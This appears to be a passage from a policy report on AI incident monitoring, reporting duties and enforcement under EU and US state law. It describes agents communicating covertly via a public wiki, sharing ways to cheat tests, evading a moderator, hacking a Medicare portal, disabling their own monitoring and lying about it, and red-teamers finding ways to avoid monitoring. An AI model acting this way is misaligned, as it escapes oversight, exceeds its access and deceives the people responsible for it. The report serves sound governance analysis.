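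The study's figures probably understate how common monitoring is, and they are better evidence of how rarely the public hears about it. News reports seldom describe a company's internal checks, and a company that catches a fault early may fix it before anybody writes about it. Article 72 also did not yet bind any of these companies, on the Commission's reading of the amendment.

Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of this gap may come from the scoring, because the compliance score depended partly on how the company detected the incident. To find out whether monitoring prevents harm, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without it, including systems that never caused an incident.

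Even the largest developers do not always monitor their own systems thoroughly. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally.

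## Reporting serious incidents

If monitoring reveals serious harm, a company may have only days to tell an authority. The authority can then order a correction, warn other users and look for similar cases. The main laws differ on what a company must report, and two cases involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 tested their definitions.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
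| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
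| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, a category largely modelled on California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

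Illinois will also require large frontier developers to report safety incidents from the start of 2027.

The deadline in the second row comes from the Code. Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. It could also argue that a break-in is reportable only if it causes one of the four harms in the Act's definition, which does not mention cybersecurity.

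### Indirect harm and the start of the clock

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of those harms. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission interprets this broadly, so a wrong medical analysis is reportable even if it harms the patient only after a doctor acts on it. The Commission's draft guidance also mentions qualified applicants who lose out in a discriminatory selection procedure. The seller of the CV tool could not avoid reporting such a case on the grounds that the bank's recruiters made the final decision.

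The provider may find it hard to tell that an incident has happened. One rejected applicant aged 58 does not prove age discrimination, and a pattern appears only when somebody compares many scores. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider must therefore report immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

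The reporting period may start before the provider learns of the incident, because the article also refers to when "where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose the bank realises on 1 March 2028 that the tool marks down older applicants, but doesn't tell the seller until 10 March. If the bank's knowledge counts, the report is due on 16 March and the seller has six days left. Article 26 is meant to prevent this delay by requiring the bank to inform the seller immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

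The seller could reply that a causal link is part of the definition of a serious incident, so nobody is "aware" of an incident before suspecting the tool. That reading seems reasonable but risky to rely on. The article allows an incomplete first report, so the seller can file what it knows and then spend a week testing pairs of CVs. If the tool is also discriminating in several other countries, the case may be a widespread infringement, which the seller must report within two days.

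Article 20 requires the seller to correct a faulty tool immediately, but Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The safest order is to switch the tool off, keep an exact copy, notify the authority and then fix the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident.

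Companies that already report under equivalent EU rules, and makers of medical devices, use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental-rights duties. In Article 75(1a), the July 2026 amendment added a way to report incidents to the AI Office for systems it supervises. If the language-model developer itself sold the CV tool, it would report to that office.

Article 73, like the monitoring duty, probably has no practical effect until systems begin to count as high-risk, which for the CV tool means 2 December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, but it had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026.

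### What goes into a report

Incident reporting for general-purpose models is further along. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes what the Code requires.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

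Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen its model's weights. The initial report is due by 6 March. If the developer files it that day, the first update is due by 3 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

The Commission has stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. As act legal pointed out, the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is a small practical flaw.

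### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on ordinary web-research tasks, apparently with a time limit, and left each other answers so they could finish sooner.

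Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, set out the sequence of events:

- **11 May:** agents make test edits on another wiki.
- **24 May:** they start posting lists of links on DSEwiki.
- **2 June:** a human moderator notices the posts and deletes them as spam.
- **16 June:** activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** the agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order, and save copies under names that begin with "ZZZ".
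- **22 June:** the edits stop, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

The public learned about this on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Published counts range from about 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI had known for weeks. Nolan (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later but denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

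On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI and was investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It would not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported in time.

The claim in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) that a failure of detection was to blame is doubtful. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives evidence that OpenAI knew about its agents' activity, including visits to the wiki from the company's own internet addresses just before the activity stopped. If OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, it noticed them within about six weeks of the first test edits. It then took longer than that to tell anyone else.

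### Which definition fits the wiki

Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so the case shows where each definition stops:

- **Article 73** does not apply, because general web research is not a high-risk use.
- **The four harms behind Article 55** fit poorly. Nobody was hurt, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. The moderator lost time and the site filled up with junk, but that is hardly serious harm to property.
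- **The Code's cybersecurity category** fits a little better, because the agents used someone else's website for a purpose its owners never intended. But anyone could edit the wiki, so they did not have to break in.
- **California's law** requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with one exception for models that deceive their developer. The agents did share ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests. To make the case reportable, that would have to be deception that subverted the company's controls and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

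Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) similarly concluded that the European Code has no clear place for misalignment (a system not following human intentions) that causes no breach and no measurable harm. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki incident as misalignment.

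Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The deadline depends on which duty applied. If OpenAI knew of the incident by 22 June, a report on a cybersecurity breach was due by 27 June, and one on serious harm to property by 7 July. If the incident fitted neither category, OpenAI had no deadline and may have reported voluntarily. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a released model, which could affect whether the Act applied.

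### The Medicare portal

A second case did involve a break-in. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released.

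OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

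Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach that month. He said that nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office:

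| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

If the Act had covered this internal agent, the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would probably have applied. Counted from 12 August, that limit would have shortened the wait by about 24 days, but the report would have gone to authorities in Brussels, not Canberra. None of the duties in the first table requires a developer to warn an organisation that its agent has broken into the organisation's systems, although the victim usually has the most urgent need to know. Under California's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm is generally not reportable.

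### OpenAI's own reports

After the wiki story, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such events. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

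These reports add to what the public knows because they cover behaviour that no law clearly required OpenAI to disclose. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and readers do not know how many it left out, so they cannot tell from 19 reports whether misbehaviour is becoming more common or OpenAI is just looking harder for it.

Legal reporting also begins with the company's own judgement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate possible incidents flagged by automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, then decide whether the law requires a report. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This is closer to California's category of deception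 than the wiki is, but OpenAI would be the first to decide whether it "materially" raised catastrophic risk.

### What public records of incidents show

Mumtaz and colleagues also looked for evidence of reporting in their study of 480 incidents. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems in use, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, pure misinformation and copyright disputes. Their text analysis covered nine provisions in the AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's framework.

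Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of a report to an authority in 82.9% of the incidents that seemed serious enough to fall under Article 73. Like the study's monitoring figures, this one is weak evidence of what companies did, because a journalist who writes about a faulty system may never learn that the company reported it to officials. The researchers have also not yet compared their automated coding with legal experts' judgement.

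Outsiders nevertheless brought most of these incidents to light, so a reporting system should have a way to hear from journalists, users and researchers.

### Lessons from crash reports

Reporting on automated vehicles has a longer record. In June 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash, so it cannot delay reporting by disputing blame. But the data therefore include many crashes that were someone else's fault, such as a human driver rear-ending a stationary robotaxi.

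NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed and has used them to find problems. In May 2024 it began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo after 22 reports of collisions or erratic driving. Waymo later recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. One minor collision with a gate would probably not have led to a recall.

NHTSA has also had to enforce the reporting duty. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's first reports left out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports months late.

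Crash counts do not show which company is safer, because companies do not have to report the distance their cars drive. If one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 in 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but four times the rate. Companies whose cars send back more data also learn about more crashes. Reports on AI agents would have the same weakness unless developers also disclosed how many tasks the agents carried out.

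A vehicle crash is also much easier to define than an AI incident. A similarly simple rule for agents might require a report whenever an agent accesses or changes another organisation's systems without authorisation. That rule would clearly cover the Medicare breach, but it might not cover the wiki case, because the wiki's pages were open to everyone, unless it also applied to agents that go outside the boundaries their developer set.

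### Harm or near misses

The wiki is a good example of why near misses should be reported. It came only weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, in which another group of agents also set up a message board. If a regulator had heard about the first board in June, it could have asked OpenAI how it would prevent a second, and other developers could have checked their own agents. Reporting might not have stopped the break-in, which happened even though OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki.

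The main objection to requiring reports of worrying behaviour that caused no harm is that there could be too many. If one in a million agent runs contained something worrying, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and officials could easily miss the important ones. Developers might also look less hard for odd behaviour if every discovery created legal work. A harm threshold keeps the number down and is easier to apply, at least when the harm is obvious, such as a death or a power cut.

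The Code asks for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. Regular totals would be a sensible addition. Developers could report each unauthorised intrusion promptly and summarise less serious events every few months, along with the number of runs they examined. Officials could then ask about a sudden rise without reading every case.

### Who may read the reports

European incident reports go to authorities, and California exempts its own from public-records requests. Companies are more likely to be frank if rivals, journalists and claimants' lawyers cannot immediately read their reports. Early publication can also be dangerous. If OpenAI had described the weakness in the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed it, other attackers could have exploited it.

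Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's account of the wiki until researchers rebuilt the pages, and they still cannot tell whether its report to the Commission was late. Secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from incidents. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but that is too slow for a danger that may recur within weeks.

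NHTSA's practice suggests a better balance. Publication lets others compare companies' reports with what they already know, although the Cruise case shows that companies do not always report everything frankly, even when they expect publication. For AI incidents, an authority could receive the full report at once and publish a shorter version after the weakness has been fixed.

### Deadlines and detection

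New York will require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A short deadline helps when an agent is still active or other organisations have the same weakness, but it takes staff away from containing the damage, and first accounts are often wrong. The European approach, a brief first report followed by updates, mostly solves these problems, provided that authorities do not punish honest early mistakes.

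The Medicare case suggests that deadlines alone don't ensure prompt reporting. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the breach, and all these deadlines depend in some way on when a company learns of an incident. A company that searches its logs less thoroughly may therefore have fewer reports to file. Legislators could set the deadline from when the company *should* have known, as some other areas of law do. That would reward good monitoring, but officials would have to decide with hindsight which signs among billions of runs the company should have noticed.

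Reports from outsiders would help with incidents like the one on the wiki, where a moderator saw the posts on 2 June but had no reason to connect them with OpenAI. California's law gives the public a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. But outsiders would probably have missed the Medicare breach. Services Australia learned about it from OpenAI's email, 83 days after it happened, and only OpenAI had logs showing what its agent had done.

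## Who checks compliance, and what the checks have found

Incident reports, technical files and test results all come from the company they describe. The table lists the ways to check them, from least to most independent.

| Check | Who picks the checker | What the checker sees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own assessment | The provider | Everything the provider has, but little of a rented model | The provider |
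| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company | Policies, sampled records and staff, within the scope the company chose | The company |
| Illinois audits of frontier developers, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Whatever shows if the developer followed its framework | Presumably the developer |
| Notified body | The provider, from bodies that governments designate | The technical file, quality system and data; the model itself as a last resort | The provider |
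| Investigation by an authority | The authority acts itself | Documents and data; code or the model if necessary | The public, and sometimes the offender |

### Self-assessment and paid auditors

The seller of the CV tool follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act. Its staff confirm that its quality management system complies with Article 17, compare the technical file with the Act's requirements, and check that the tool's development and monitoring match the file. They then sign the declaration of conformity. The same procedure applies to nearly all uses listed in Annex III.

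The seller's staff know the product best, but they also want to sell it. Suppose the seller has an annual turnover of €20 million and could save €50,000 by skipping some tests. Small companies face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, which here means €600,000. If the seller cared only about the fine, it would run the tests only if the chance of paying the maximum exceeded:

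50,000 / 600,000 ≈ 8.3%

An authority that inspected one hiring tool in fifty each year would fall well short of that. The seller also risks a recall, lawsuits and lost customers, which may deter it more than the fine. The European Union's July amendment gave small mid-caps the same lower cap.

An outside body certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but the company hires that body and decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. Auditors normally make a short visit every year and repeat the full audit every third year. They check samples, so they could miss a badly run test even if the company's testing procedure was sound.

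The Illinois audits will be compulsory, which is a clear advantage. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing. And if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer that promised little would pass most easily.

### Notified bodies

A provider of a biometric system may assess itself if it fully follows harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body. The Commission has cited only one standard so far, so delays in standardisation increase demand for notified bodies. For Annex III systems, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years, after which the provider needs a reassessment.

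Experience with medical devices shows how limited such a check can be. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the rules of the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to make unannounced visits or test the devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem.

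The July amendment lists codes for the kinds of system a body may assess, in an attempt to match assessors to the technology. Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition have separate codes, and other codes cover technologies such as generative AI and agents.

Bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices can also assess high-risk AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to those products. To continue after that, bodies need a designation under the AI Act. The amendment allows a single application for this designation where the product law already provides for one.

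If the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which delegates the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but it can no longer shop around for a lenient assessor. This is awkward because the AI Office may later have to investigate a system that a notified body approved on the Commission's behalf.

### The AI Office's two sets of powers

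The AI Office has one set of powers over general-purpose models and another over systems that a model's developer, or another company in the same group, builds on the model. Guides often confuse the two.

| | General-purpose models | Systems the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 88–94 and 101 | Articles 75–75d and 99 |
| Information | Requests for documents and information | Simple requests, or binding decisions |
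| Inspection | Evaluation of the model, including its code and weights | Access to the system, explanations, and visits to premises in the EU |
| Orders | Comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Correct, restrict, withdraw or recall the system |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information |
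| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

For large companies, the limit is the higher figure in each pair. Christoph calculated that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for model developers that refuse information or access as for other breaches. Christoph gave a 1% ceiling for such refusals, but that ceiling belongs to the rules on systems.

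If the language-model developer sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would use its powers over systems if the tool discriminated, and its powers over models if the developer had not tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks. A national authority would supervise the bank that uses the tool, because the bank belongs to a different corporate group. National authorities also keep control of some sensitive systems, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, even when one company makes both the model and the system.

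A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can send the office a reasoned request to act. The office then has four months to say whether it will. Members of the public can also file complaints.

Before deciding that a system breaks the rules, the office must send the company its preliminary findings. If the company offers commitments, the office can make them binding and close the case without finding a breach. The office must publish its final decisions. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The office can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible.

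Daily penalties put pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, and the penalty could reach 5% of that, or €500,000 a day. After 219 days, the total would equal the maximum one-off fine of 3% of annual turnover. Article 101 contains no such daily penalty for models, although delaying an evaluation of a dangerous model could do more harm than delaying an inspection of a hiring tool.

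The AI Office's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 93, it can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's commitments on systemic risk binding. This resembles EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on models took effect on 2 August. The AI Office opened a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies to report suspected breaches by the provider of a model they build on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

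On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative before August but now expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

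Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered:

- **Security:** how developers prevent people, or AI systems, from stealing a model, including by physically protecting the infrastructure.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers respond to outsiders' safety recommendations.
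- **Monitoring:** how developers watch what people do with a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. The number suggests that compliance was patchy a year after the duty began, but some of these companies may not have broken the law. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and ignoring an informal letter is not a breach. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

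The Commission's tone sharpened in September, when OpenAI's agents were in the news over the German wiki. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were still more than a year away.

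In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their AI systems, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

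Stanciuc reported that a spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The first four months of enforcement had therefore produced requests and a public warning, but no official finding on whether either company had broken the law.

This is not unusually slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, an investigation of OpenAI opened in January 2027 would reach a decision around the end of 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced its current models several times.

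### Staff and expertise

Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI safety work and the supervision of general-purpose models may not match exactly, but the gap in staffing is large. The July amendment gave the office more systems to supervise and promised it adequate resources, but didn't specify a staff number or a budget.

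The Commission can appoint outside experts, and a Scientific Panel of 60 people advises it. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also announces a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, with the aim of having that capacity ready by 2027. Until then, the Commission may find it harder to evaluate a model well than to demand access to it.

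Regulators can save effort by concentrating on the companies that have promised least. In its guidelines, the Commission says it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests for information. This is efficient if signing is a good indicator of compliance. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and their agents still caused the incidents that the Commission is now examining.

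### Enforcement in the American states

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may see a breach long before an official does. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In an early dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer with a vague framework is therefore harder to prosecute than one that makes precise promises.

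The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 does not directly require a safe design, so for a claim under that law, the state would have to prove something narrower, such as that OpenAI departed from its framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

California's general unfair competition law covers a much wider range of business conduct than SB 53. Its penalties reach only $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order a company to change its practices. If the state wins under a general law like this one, the case will show that California can hold a developer responsible for unsafe agents, but it will provide little evidence about whether SB 53 works.

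### Studies of whether developers keep their promises

Researchers have scored companies mainly on voluntary promises, and the results give some idea of what regulators can expect. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the White House in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

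A score of zero means that outsiders had no evidence that the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The AI Office's August questions about theft could fill this gap in the evidence, since companies can answer them confidentially.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, assessed the content of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make the company pause development.

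The criteria are demanding, and a low score partly reflects how young the field is. But SB 53 requires companies to follow these frameworks, so a company could comply fully with one that scored 8%.

Unlike those two studies, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) examined a company's internal systems. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, had deep access to OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks and found several ways an agent could avoid it.

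### Paperwork without protection

Critics worry that companies will perfect their documents and neglect the harms that the documents describe. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of how this could happen even if everyone acts rationally. In terms of the hiring example, it works like this:

1. The seller chooses how open its tool is to inspection, t, and how much it does to prevent harm, e.
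2. The bank buys the tool only if t reaches a required minimum. It then chooses how closely to monitor the tool, m.
3. The regulator can punish the seller only if it has evidence, which is more likely when t and m are high.

The seller is only as open as the minimum requires, because more openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. The bank monitors less if changing suppliers would be expensive, because evidence of a fault is less useful to a customer who cannot easily leave. Less monitoring produces less evidence, and the seller then does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance".

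In their worked example, the seller's effort is:

e = 1 − exp(−t − m)/(1 + m) + A

A is the added risk of punishment that independent audits create. The probability of harm is 0.6 − e, and e cannot exceed 0.6. With a minimum t of 0.2, the results are:

| Situation | Switching cost | A | Monitoring, m | Effort, e | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
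| Easier to switch, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, strong audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The seller's documents would look the same in all three rows. The last row changes two things at once, which makes easier switching look more important than it is. According to the paper's appendix, audits alone eliminate the harm once A reaches about 0.42, however hard it is to switch.

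The numbers are invented, so they cannot be used to predict how much real audits would help. The model also leaves out reputation and competition. It predicts that no seller will be more open than necessary, yet IBM discloses nearly everything the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that audits can become ceremonial, with auditor and company both benefiting from appearing rigorous. Such an audit would add almost nothing to A.

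Defenders of documentation duties reply that records give a regulator something to test, and the model lends them some support. If the bank does no monitoring and there are no audits, the seller's effort is 1 − exp(−t), where t is the required openness. Doubling t from 0.2 to 0.4 raises effort from 0.18 to 0.33. Stricter documentation duties therefore reduce harm in the model, as long as they produce evidence that a regulator can use.

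The CV tool's file could provide such evidence. If the seller sold a version that had failed the limit set beforehand, the dated records would prove that. An official could also rerun the 1,000 test applications and compare the results with the signed report. Without the file, the seller could claim that it had never set a limit or that it had tested something else.

Uuk summarised an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain and other groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations itself, starting with how much computing power developers use and what their evaluations find.
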